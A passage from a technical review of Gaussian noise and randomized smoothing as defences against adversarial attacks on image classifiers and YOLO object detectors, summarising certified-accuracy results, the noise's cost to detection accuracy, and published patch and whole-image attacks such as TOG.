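This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' argument that training a model to tolerate noise undermines the defence. They asked what the random draw adds to a given model, whereas a certificate measures the robustness of the whole system, whatever the source of that robustness. The more noisy copies of an image the base classifier gets right, the larger pA and the radius become.

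Retraining a large model is expensive, and someone who uses a classifier through a commercial service can't retrain it. Salman and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier. They add noise to each copy of the image, remove it with the denoiser, and classify the result. The theorem applies with the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier, so the guarantee still holds.

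The denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the adversarial perturbation, which is much harder to find or remove. Many earlier defences tried to filter out perturbations directly, and adaptive attacks broke them.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ. On CIFAR-10, they got better results by training it so that the classifier gave the denoised image the same label as the clean one than by training it only to reproduce the clean image's pixels. On ImageNet, their denoisers raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when trained without access to the classifier. A network trained on noise reached 52%. They also put denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services.

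### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise. Each step of the diffusion process has its own noise level. The defender finds the step that matches σ, rescales the noisy image to fit that step, and uses the model to estimate the clean image. An existing classifier then labels the estimate, and neither model needs further training.

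With a large diffusion model and a classifier that scores 88.6% on clean images, they certified 1,000 ImageNet images using 10,000 noisy copies each:

| σ | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 (0.25) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 128 (0.5) | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 255 (1.0) | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

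At σ = 64, the vote lowers clean accuracy by about six points, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 22 points above Cohen and colleagues' result. Part of this gain comes from a better classifier trained on more data. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, a smaller classifier trained only on that dataset reached 55.7% certified accuracy, against 63.0% for one trained first on a larger collection. Briefly training the smaller classifier on denoised images raised its accuracy to 63.8%, so adapting to the denoiser's output helped about as much as the extra data.

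Diffusion models normally generate an image over many steps, adding a little fresh noise at each. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step worked better for classification, because the full process produced sharper images but invented details that weren't in the original. A multi-step method without fresh noise did better still, raising the smaller classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 64% to 73% at σ = 128.

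They suspect that invented details also explain the weaker results under strong noise. At radius 3.0 their method certified 13.1% of images, while several networks trained specifically for smoothing had certified 20% or more. The method is also slow. They report that one pass through both models takes 1.5 seconds per image, and at that rate 10,000 copies would take about four hours. Some other defences pass an image through a diffusion model without a vote, and they provide no certificate.

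### The limit for L∞ attacks

Certified radii are measured in the L2 norm, while most attacks on image models have an L∞ limit. Dividing an L2 radius by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, gives the L∞ radius it guarantees. An L2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3 grey levels per value on a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, but only up to 0.33 on a 224-by-224 image.

Three theoretical papers from 2020 largely ruled out avoiding this loss with another kind of noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise distribution that guarantees L∞ robustness for every base classifier needs a variance that grows in proportion to d·ε² on almost every pixel, so the standard deviation must grow as ε·√d. For ε = 4 and a 224-by-224 image, that product is about 1,550 grey levels, the level at which noise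 matched the attack in the linear model. The exact requirement also depends on a constant and on how far the top label leads, but Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise must eventually drown out the image.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches the same limit. For a fixed amount of noise, drawn independently for each pixel, the largest L∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks as 1/√d, and no such distribution beats Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), by Yang and colleagues, derives the best shape of noise for each norm. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits Yang and colleagues with first noticing the effect of dimension, and proposes smoothing in a lower-dimensional space as a partial remedy.

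Larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the L2 radius, because a classifier can average each block of four pixels and so halve the noise. But √d also doubles, so the per-pixel change covered by the guarantee stays the same. Higher resolution alone therefore needn't weaken the L∞ guarantee, but it doesn't make the guarantee large enough to cover ordinary attacks.

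These limits apply to guarantees that assume nothing about the base classifier. A smoothed network may well resist many L∞ attacks far beyond its certified radius, but attacks are again needed to test that resistance.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each image. They use one vote to choose σ and a second vote, with noise at that level, to choose the label. Each vote has a certified radius, and an attacker cannot change the chosen σ within the first vote's radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. On ImageNet, they compared the method with their own runs of Carlini and colleagues' system and with Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies σ.

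| Method | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 128 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 255 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. It is still slightly worse than a fixed σ of 128 up to radius 1.5, so on ImageNet its advantage over that simpler choice is at radius 2.0, where it certifies 17% of images. The second vote adds about 60% to the computing time. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significant gains from training the classifier to cope with the distortions that the diffusion model introduces.

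Many papers summarise such results as an average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. They also found that training methods raise the average by improving results on easy images, while results on hard images get worse. Certified accuracy at several fixed radii is harder to inflate in this way.

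Certificates without noise are improving too, though they remain well behind on ImageNet. A network is 1-Lipschitz if moving its input by some L2 distance never moves its output by more than that distance. The gap between its top two scores gives a certified radius after a single run, with no sampling and no chance of error. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled one to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0, with 41.0% clean accuracy. An earlier competing method certified 14.2%, but Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier had reached 54.3%, using models trained on additional data.

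Most of the other 2026 work aims to reduce the computation needed for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise spreads through a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as sampling. Its certificates presumably depend on how well the approximation matches the real network. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates the predictions once on other images.

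*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces the certification step to a single run. Choosing the label still requires a vote over 50 copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it is marginal, meaning that the error rate holds on average over many inputs and not separately for each one.

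## What Gaussian noise costs an object detector when there is no attack

A classifier can often rely on a single large object, but a detector also has to find objects only a few pixels wide, so it depends more on the fine detail that noise damages most. When attacks are rare, nearly all the images degraded by the noise are ones that were never attacked.

### How noise removes a true detection

The first layers of a detector respond to edges and texture. Noise adds random edges and texture across the whole image, so the real ones stand out less. Later layers can average over many pixels, but this helps large shapes much more than small details. At σ = 30, noise typically shifts the average brightness of a 30 × 30 pixel patch by one grey level, and that of a 3 × 3 patch by 10. A nearby car door stays clear, but a distant headlight may disappear if it is only 10 or 15 levels brighter than its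 surroundings.

The loss of detail lowers the confidence scores. In recent YOLO versions, the network computes a raw score r for each class and converts it into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

A confidence threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponds to r = 0. Suppose the raw scores in a test set are normally distributed with a mean of 3 for large objects and 0.75 for small objects, and a standard deviation of 1.5 for each group. Suppose also that noise lowers every raw score by 0.75.

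| Objects | Median score, clean → noisy | Found at threshold 0.5 | Found at threshold 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 0.95 → 0.90 | 98% → 93% | 99.7% → 98.7% |
| Small | 0.68 → 0.50 | 69% → 50% | 89% → 77% |

The noise lowers all the raw scores equally, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector loses 19 points of recall on small objects and only 4 on large ones, because many more of the small objects scored just above the threshold without noise. Low-contrast objects are at risk for the same reason.

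Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would recover the lost objects in this example but would also produce more false boxes. The AP might barely change, since it depends only on the ranking of the boxes.

Noise also makes boxes less accurate. If a box of width w shifts sideways by d pixels, its IoU with the original is (w − d)/(w + d). A box 100 pixels wide can shift by 33 pixels before its IoU drops below 0.5, but only by 14 before it drops below 0.75 and by less than 3 for 0.95. For a box 20 pixels wide, the limits are about 7, 3 and 0.5 pixels. Small errors in locating an edge therefore lower AP at strict IoU thresholds first.

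*What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, attributes most apparent localisation errors to the classification part of the network. This could happen if the network produces a well-placed box but gives a higher score to a worse one nearby, and non-maximum suppression deletes the better box. Noise that changes the order of the scores could shift the final box without changing any predicted coordinates.

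Whereas noise obscures fine detail, *From Spatial to Spectral* (2026) modifies detectors to preserve more of it. In tests on drone footage and pictures of tiny people, detectors that preserved more detail missed fewer objects and misplaced fewer boxes.

### Resizing and clipping

Detectors usually resize images to a fixed input size, often 640 pixels across, so the σ that reaches the network depends on whether the noise is added before or after resizing. Shrinking an image by a factor of k with plain averaging replaces each k-by-k block of pixels with its mean. The mean of k² independent noise values has a standard deviation of σ/k, so shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels across to 640 this way reduces noise of σ = 30 to σ = 10.

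Bilinear interpolation, the default in most YOLO software, blends only the four pixels nearest to each sampling point, however much the image shrinks. With the usual alignment, shrinking by a factor of 2 puts each sampling point midway between four pixels, which halves σ. Shrinking by a factor of 3 puts each point exactly on one pixel, so σ stays at 30.

The method used to shrink a noisy image can greatly affect a detector's accuracy. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler, 2026) trained five YOLO versions to find 23 kinds of workshop tool, then added strong noise to the test images before shrinking them. With area averaging, the YOLOv8 models had a mean mAP of 78% over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, close to their 81% on clean images. With bilinear interpolation, their mean was only 29%. The other four versions showed similar gaps. The test used salt-and-pepper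 noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and the models had trained on a milder form of it. The gap may therefore be quite different for Gaussian noise, although averaging also reduces Gaussian noise.

A defender who wants the network to receive a known σ should add the noise after resizing. Niżeniec and colleagues did so in their COCO tests, and they suggest that this made the noise more disruptive there.

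Clipping is a smaller problem. Software that saves a noisy image moves any value below 0 or above 255 to the nearest limit, so noise can only brighten a black pixel or darken a white one. A black pixel brightens on average by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, which is 12 grey levels at σ = 30. A white pixel darkens by the same amount, while a mid-grey pixel keeps nearly the same average value.

Clipping reduces contrast in dark and bright areas. If a dark coat at level 10 is in front of a shadow at level 0, the difference between them falls from 10 levels to fewer than 6 on average after the noise is added. Clipping also narrows the spread of the noise, to 58% of σ at pure black, so less information is lost than the drop in contrast suggests. Shrinking the image later averages out the random variation but leaves the shift in brightness that clipping causes. A defence that adds noise to the values in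 memory can skip clipping, but the network then receives values outside the range it trained on.

### YOLOv8 to YOLOv12 with σ up to 30

The July 2026 preprint *Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection* tests the medium-sized models of five YOLO versions, from YOLOv8m to YOLOv12m. The researchers trained each model on clean images and tested it with Gaussian noise at σ = 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30.

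Without an attack, Gaussian noise reduced detection accuracy modestly. YOLOv8m's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.899 to 0.891 at σ = 10 and to 0.868 at σ = 30. At σ = 30, its mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 fell by almost twice as many points, from 0.661 to 0.605, as one would expect if noise shifts boxes as well as removing them. YOLOv10m's mAP at 0.5 fell from 0.877 to 0.848, and its recall fell from 84.7% to 80.6%.

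Precision changed less than recall, and YOLOv8m's rose to about 91% at σ = 20 before declining again. The noise seems mostly to have removed true boxes rather than added false ones. In a sample picture of two people, most of the models found both at σ = 1 to 5, with confidence scores of about 0.80 to 0.92. At σ = 20 to 30, several found only one person, and scores dropped to between 0.34 and 0.60. This is only one picture, but a drop that large would harm a detector with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5 much more than the change in mAP suggests. The recall figures may also understate the harm, because the Ultralytics software used in the study normally reports recall at the threshold that best balances it with precision.

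The study's main limitation is its data, a single collection of 1,339 images of people and person-like objects such as statues, mannequins and robots. Only 15% of them, about 200 images, form the test set. Most of the images are about 500 by 375 pixels, so the detector enlarges them, and the noise is not averaged out as it would be if they were shrunk.

The researchers also tried to recover the losses by denoising the images and retraining each detector on them. Their averages show the opposite of their claim that this "recovers a substantial fraction of the lost accuracy". The table gives the change in mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 compared with no denoising, averaged over the five models and the five nonzero noise levels.

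| Denoiser | Change in mAP (points) |
| --- | --- |
| BM3D, which averages similar blocks of the image | −0.5 |
| Gaussian blur | −0.9 |
| DnCNN, a network that predicts the noise | −1.3 |
| Autoencoder tuned by an automatic search | −3.2 |
| Plain autoencoder | −3.5 |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, which can easily lose fine detail. YOLOv8m scored 0.844 with Gaussian blur at σ = 30, compared with 0.868 without denoising. The differences between the three best denoisers are too small to mean much. YOLOv11m with BM3D scored only 0.793 at σ = 5, an outlier that suggests retraining on so few images gives erratic results.

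### Other measurements on the same scale

Other studies report much larger losses, partly because they use much more noise. Bakir and Bakir (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of YOLO Object Detection Algorithm*, trained YOLOv5 to recognise 43 types of military aircraft and tested it with 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% noise. These percentages are σ on the 0–1 scale, so even the 30% noise, which they describe as a "very small amount", has a σ of about 77 on the 0–255 scale, and the 100% noise has a σ of 255.

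Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) used more moderate noise in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*. They tested five sizes of YOLO12 on the COCO validation images, with σ between 10 and 30 in one test and between 35 and 55 in another.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that many studies use. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, blur, snow and fog, at five severities each. In the benchmark's public code, the five Gaussian noise levels have a σ of roughly 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97. *Defending Object Detection Models against Image Distortions* (Ofori-Oduro and Amer, 2024) tested YOLOv4 on the same 15 corruptions and reported the results for Gaussian noise separately. The table assumes that this study kept the standard severities.

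| σ | Detector and images | IoU threshold | mAP, clean → noisy | Share of clean mAP lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | YOLOv8m, people | 0.5 | 89.9% → 89.1% | 1% |
| 30 | YOLOv8m, people | 0.5 | 89.9% → 86.8% | 3% |
| 30 | YOLOv8m, people | 0.5–0.95 | 66.1% → 60.5% | 8% |
| 10–30 | YOLO12 extra-large, COCO | 0.5–0.95 | 55.1% → 49.0% | 11% |
| 10–30 | YOLO12 nano, COCO | 0.5–0.95 | 40.5% → 30.6% | 25% |
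| 35–55 | YOLO12 extra-large, COCO | 0.5–0.95 | 55.1% → 40.1% | 27% |
| 35–55 | YOLO12 nano, COCO | 0.5–0.95 | 40.5% → 16.5% | 59% |
| about 46 | YOLOv4, PASCAL VOC | 0.5 | 83.3% → 52.8% | 37% |
| about 20–97, averaged | YOLOv4, COCO | 0.5 | 62.1% → 34.8% | 44% |
| 77 | YOLOv5, aircraft | probably 0.5 | 73.5% → 48.6% | 34% |
| 128 | YOLOv5, aircraft | probably 0.5 | 73.5% → 35.6% | 52% |
| 204 | YOLOv5, aircraft | probably 0.5 | 73.5% → 24.4% | 67% |
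| 255 | YOLOv5, aircraft | probably 0.5 | 73.5% → 23.5% | 68% |

Noise with a σ of about 10 reduces accuracy only slightly in the one study that isolates it. At around 30, close to the level that Zhang and Liang used to defend a classifier, the loss ranges from slight to serious. Above about 40, every detector in the table loses at least a quarter of its mAP, and an ordinary YOLOv3 loses most of its accuracy at a σ of about 64 unless a denoiser cleans the image first.

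The aircraft detector seems to do surprisingly well at σ = 77. This may be partly because its images contain only 1.6 labelled objects on average. Bakir and Bakir also added the noise to the stored images before the detector processed them, so shrinking the images may have removed some of it. The noise harmed the classification of aircraft types more than the mAP might indicate, since nearly all the detected aircraft in the sample pictures at σ = 77 and 128 had the wrong type.

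Clipping probably explains why increasing σ from 204 to 255 made almost no difference. On a mid-grey pixel, clipping reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 105 when σ is 204 and about 110 when σ is 255.

### Object size, model size and kind of damage

The collection of people is probably an easy test, because many of its pictures come from PASCAL VOC, whose images are fairly simple. Michaelis and colleagues found that, averaged over all the corruptions, Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, kept 60% of its clean AP on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. The PASCAL figure uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the other two average over stricter thresholds. This explains some of the difference between PASCAL and the other two, but not the difference between COCO and Cityscapes.

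In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in detectors that search for whatever objects a text prompt names. Image damage impaired detection less for objects at least 96 pixels across than for those of 32 pixels or less, and detectors did best when an image contained only one or two objects. These results are for pixelation, which destroys fine detail differently from noise.

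Detectors sometimes lose more accuracy on large objects than on small ones. In *OD-VIRAT*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on surveillance footage filmed mostly from rooftops, and averaged the results over Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and elastic distortion. RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 lost 41% of its AP on small objects and 26% on large ones. But all five sizes of YOLOX, a YOLO-style detector, lost a greater share on large objects. The largest YOLOX model lost 20% on small objects and 28% on large ones. The effect of a stricter IoU threshold also varied. The largest YOLOX model lost 29% of its AP at a threshold of 0.5 and 38% at 0.75, while the three smallest lost slightly more at 0.5 than at 0.75.

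The evidence on model size is more consistent. In Karimov and colleagues' tests, larger models lost a smaller share of their mAP at σ = 10 to 30. The nano model lost 24.5%, and the larger models lost 18.5%, 13.3%, 12.0% and 11.1%, in order of increasing size. With noise at σ = 35 to 55, the extra-large model was about as accurate as the nano model was on clean images, but it takes 16 times as long to run.

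In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues found a weaker advantage from a better backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points of AP on COCO with each of four backbones, so a better backbone raised AP on clean images but did not reduce the loss. In YOLO12, by contrast, the larger models also lose fewer points, with the extra-large model losing 6 and the nano 10 at the weaker noise level. Pathak and colleagues likewise found that the largest version of YOLO-World kept 27% of its clean mAP under pixelation, while the smallest kept 14%.

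Single-draw noise needs little computation, which helps cheap devices most, but these often run small detectors, which lose the most accuracy. Many such devices also store the model's numbers as 8-bit integers to save time. Karimov and colleagues found that this increased the nano model's accuracy loss at σ = 10 to 30 from 24.5% to 29.4%, and the large model's from 12.0% to 18.4%. Choosing the integer ranges with a mixture of clean and damaged images helped the extra-large model but did not consistently help the others.

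Gaussian noise also reduces a detector's accuracy more than some other kinds of preprocessing do. Most of the YOLO12 models lost less than 2% of their mAP under heavy JPEG compression or reduced contrast, and 12% to 13% under moderate blur. The total change in pixel values doesn't predict the damage well. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog and extra brightness change pixel values a great deal but leave local structure intact, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels and does severe harm. Gaussian noise disturbs local structure across the whole image.

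### Training on noisy images

A detector can learn to handle noise if some of its training images are noisy. The simplest method is to add distorted copies of images to the training set. Ofori-Oduro and Amer did this for YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC. They added half as many distorted images as clean ones, divided equally among the 15 corruptions. This raised average mAP under corruption by 10.1 points and lowered mAP on clean images by 1.3 points.

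They designed a more elaborate method to avoid that loss. For each of half the training images, it

1. creates 100 copies with different random versions of one corruption, such as Gaussian noise;
2. picks 75% of the pixels at random;
3. estimates, for each of those pixels, the distribution of its values across the copies;
4. replaces the pixel with a value drawn from that distribution, and leaves the other 25% clean.

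The detector then trains on both the original and the altered images. On COCO, this raised YOLOv4's mAP under Gaussian noise from 34.8% to 50.7% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, recovering more than half of the loss, while its clean mAP stayed at 62.1%. On PASCAL VOC, mAP under noise at the middle severity rose from 52.8% to 72.5%. The detector trained on COCO also improved on PASCAL VOC without further training, from 56.1% to 74.2%, so the benefit wasn't specific to one dataset.

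For comparison, a denoising network placed in front of the unmodified YOLOv4 improved its results on PASCAL VOC by only about 5 points, averaged over three kinds of noise, and worsened its results under other corruptions.

These tests used the same kinds of corruption as the training. That would be a weakness in a detector meant for unpredictable weather, but a defender who adds the noise knows its type and σ in advance. Training for that one σ, instead of for 15 corruptions at once, might recover more of the lost accuracy.

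Training that doesn't target noise specifically helps less. Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images repainted with the textures of random artworks, to make the detector rely more on shape. Faster R-CNN's AP on COCO, averaged over all the corruptions, rose from 18.2% to 20.4%, while its clean AP fell from 36.3% to 34.6%. On small datasets, added distortions can improve results on clean images. Niżeniec and colleagues had only 439 training photographs of tools, and expanding them to 12,292 with noise, blur, rotation and colour changes raised clean mAP by about 18 to 23 points. Most of that gain presumably came from the greater variety of images rather than from the noise.

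Retraining a detector on noisy images, like retraining a classifier, loses the convenience of a defence that works with an existing model. Gao and colleagues' objection to noise training also applies to detectors, because a detector that tolerates the noise may return the same wrong boxes on attacked images whether or not noise is added.

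## Gaussian noise against attacks on YOLO-style detectors

Few studies have added Gaussian noise to attacked images before running a detector on them. The clearest published test used an adversarial patch, and the noise did not help. Most of the evidence on faint perturbations of the whole image is indirect.

### A patch that hides people

McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020), in *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, trained a square patch to stop YOLOv3 from detecting people. They changed the patch step by step to lower the "person" confidence, using EOT to average over many random positions within 25 pixels of the person. The patch's pixels could take any value from 0 to 255.

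A patch of 50 by 50 pixels lowered the detector's mean confidence on the training images from 0.904 to 0.711, and one of 70 by 70 lowered it to 0.657. A patch of 100 by 100 lowered it to 0.189, below the 0.3 threshold under which the detector discarded boxes. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser therefore used that size to test two simple defences, Gaussian noise with σ = 10 and a slight 3 by 3 pixel Gaussian blur.

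| Image | Mean confidence, 32 training images | Mean confidence, 3 test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.904 | 0.978 |
| Clean, with noise | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| Clean, with blur | 0.904 | 0.969 |
| Patch of random pixels | 0.901 | 0.989 |
| Trained patch | 0.189 | 0.297 |
| Trained patch, with noise | 0.187 | 0.153 |
| Trained patch, with blur | 0.817 | 0.937 |

The control, a patch of random pixels, covers as much of the picture as the trained patch but has almost no effect, so covering part of the scene is not enough to explain the attack.

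More noise did not help either. When McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser varied σ from 1 to 100, the mean confidence on patched images fell by less than 0.066. They also tried noise with a mean of up to 50 grey levels, which brightens the picture, and confidence again fell slightly.

The sample is very small. The patch was trained on the 32 images, and three test images are too few to establish that the drop from 0.297 to 0.153 means noise strengthened the attack. But the gap between 0.187 with noise and 0.817 with blur is too large to be due to chance.

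Mean confidence is also only a rough measure of how many people the detector finds. In the printed examples, the patch lowers the confidence to zero and blur restores it to 0.97 or 0.99, so the mean of 0.189 probably combines many images where the detector found nobody with a few where it was still confident.

### Why the patch survives noise but not blur

A colour patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. If each differs from the value it replaces by 100 grey levels, the L2 norm of the change is about 17,300, three times that of an attack that changes every value of a 416-by-416 colour image by 8 levels. In the linear model, the attack outweighs the noise by a factor of ‖δ‖/σ, which for this patch is about 1,730 at σ = 10 and 173 at σ = 100. Real detectors aren't linear, but the patch would outweigh the noise even if these estimates were much too high.

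The patch also pushes the confidence score far below the threshold. On one example image, the score was zero at the vast majority of permitted patch positions. Noise works best against attacks that barely succeed, but a patch trained to work in many positions on many images usually lowers the score more than it needs to.

Blur removes fine detail from the patch's pattern. A common 3-by-3 blur gives each pixel a weight of one half and its two neighbours a quarter each, first along the rows and then along the columns. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next disappear. Stripes that repeat every four pixels keep half their contrast, and those that repeat every 20 pixels keep 98%. A person's outline is mostly coarse detail, so it survives. Gaussian noise removes none of the pattern, because the average of many noisy copies of the patch is the original, apart from the effect of clipping.

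McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser did not adapt the patch to the blur. They planned to add blur to the random changes used in training, which would let the attacker learn a coarser pattern that survives it. They also planned to reward similar values in neighbouring pixels, to make the patch easier to print. Many patch attacks already include this smoothness reward, so blur may work less well against them.

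A small student project on the newer YOLO11 gave mixed results. In *Defending Adversarial Patches*, Constant, Boonthum-Denecke and Ruffin blurred patched images until a second model could no longer find the patch. Compared with the original images, YOLO11's confidence for a train rose from 0.73 to 0.88, but its confidence for a clock fell from 0.88 to 0.62, and it no longer detected cars that had scored 0.34. They report figures for only two images, but the results suggest that blurring an image enough to hide a patch can also hide real objects.

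### How whole-image attacks work on YOLO

TOG, the PGD-style attack by Chow and colleagues, takes its name from "targeted objectness gradient". Its vanishing version treats the scene as empty, so a candidate box with objectness C contributes

−log(1 − C)

to the loss, which is 2.3 for a box with an objectness of 0.9 and 0.01 for one with an objectness of 0.01. The attacker lowers the total:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, no objects)) )

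The most confident boxes influence the direction of each step the most. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version in which the fabrication attack raises the same objectness loss instead of lowering it, making empty regions look like objects.

TOG's resistance to noise may depend on when the attack stops. Its steps stay the same size even when the gradient is small, so running all ten can push scores far below the threshold. But Chow and colleagues also allow the attack to stop as soon as it succeeds, which could leave a hidden object's score just below the threshold.

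Other attacks target different parts of a detector. DAG (dense adversary generation) assigns a random wrong label to each region that a two-stage detector proposes, then changes the image until the detector scores those labels above the correct ones. Chow and colleagues note that it can't attack YOLO directly, because YOLO has no separate proposal stage. *Daedalus* (2019) attacks non-maximum suppression by shrinking the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap enough for the detector to treat them as duplicates. Up to 99.9% of the resulting detections are false.

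Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) tested YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 with TOG attacks on maritime images and found that the perturbations transfer between models (*Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*).

### One perturbation for a whole video

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, used TOG to compute a single vanishing perturbation for many images. They trained YOLOv3 to find nine types of military and civilian vehicle in infrared video, then computed the perturbation from vehicles 1,500 metres away and tested it on vehicles at seven other distances, from 1,000 to 4,500 metres.

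With an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels, the perturbation reduced mean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 0.55 to 0.07. Van Lier and colleagues compared it with two controls. Uniform random noise with the same budget left mAP at 0.55. Randomly shuffling the perturbation's values lowered it to 0.46, so most of the damage came from how the values were arranged. The shuffled version probably did more harm than the uniform noise because attacks like TOG tend to push many values to the limit of the budget.

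This perturbation works on thousands of frames, at distances it was not trained on, so it can't depend on the exact pixel values of any one frame. That should make it harder for noise to disrupt than a perturbation fitted to a single image. Van Lier and colleagues also added weak Gaussian noise, with a σ of about 4, to 5% of the images during training, which may have made the perturbation slightly more resistant to noise.

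They did not test noise as a defence, but their results for smaller budgets show how much partly weakening the attack could help. In a separate comparison, mAP was 0.59 without the perturbation, 0.39 with a budget of 4 grey levels, 0.16 with 6 and 0.03 with 8. A defence that halved the strength of the 8-level perturbation might therefore recover most of the lost mAP. As with classifiers, any such recovery would have to come from the curvature of the real network.

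### What random controls show

Several other studies have compared computed perturbations with random ones. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) made this comparison with patches on YOLOv2. *Attack Anything* (2024) perturbed image backgrounds and tested 19 detectors, including YOLOv5x, the largest YOLOv5 model. The last row of the table uses a perturbation computed on Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and transferred to YOLOv5x.

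| Attack | Detector and measure | Clean | Random control | Computed attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 100 patch | YOLOv3, mean confidence | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.189 |
| Patch trained for each image | YOLOv2, mAP | 76.0% | no loss | 55.4% |
| Whole image, 8 grey levels | YOLOv3, vehicle mAP | 55% | 55% | 7% |
| Background, from Mask R-CNN | YOLOv5x, COCO mAP | 68.9% | 59.3% | 52.1% |

The IoU threshold is 0.5 for the vehicles and probably for the other two mAP figures.

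In the first three rows, random changes do little or no harm. This helps to explain why weak noise reduces a detector's accuracy so little on clean images, but it also suggests that noise may be a weak defence. If random changes rarely push a visible object's score below the threshold, there is little reason to expect them to push a hidden object's score back above it. They might do so if the score surface curves in the defender's favour, as some classifiers' decision boundaries seem to do.

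In the last row, the control shows that random noise alone accounts for 9.6 of the 16.8 points that YOLOv5x lost, so less than half of the damage can be attributed to the computed pattern.

How pixel changes are arranged can matter even when they aren't computed from the detector's gradients. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) tested YOLOv3 with Perlin noise, a smoothly varying pattern used to draw textures in computer graphics. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved the detector's mAP. Uniform random noise, which lacks this structure, left mAP at about 0.34, while the most harmful pattern of Gabor noise, another structured kind, reduced it to 0.09.

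### The missing experiment

No published study seems to report a detector's mAP on both clean images and images attacked with TOG, DAG, PGD or Daedalus after adding Gaussian noise of the same stated σ to each.

There is little research on defences for object detectors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes the literature on them as more limited than that on attacks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, cover defences that compress, mask or smooth the image, but not plain added noise. The February 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues concentrates on adversarial training, in which a detector learns from attacked images. They got the best results by training on a mix of strong attacks with different aims.

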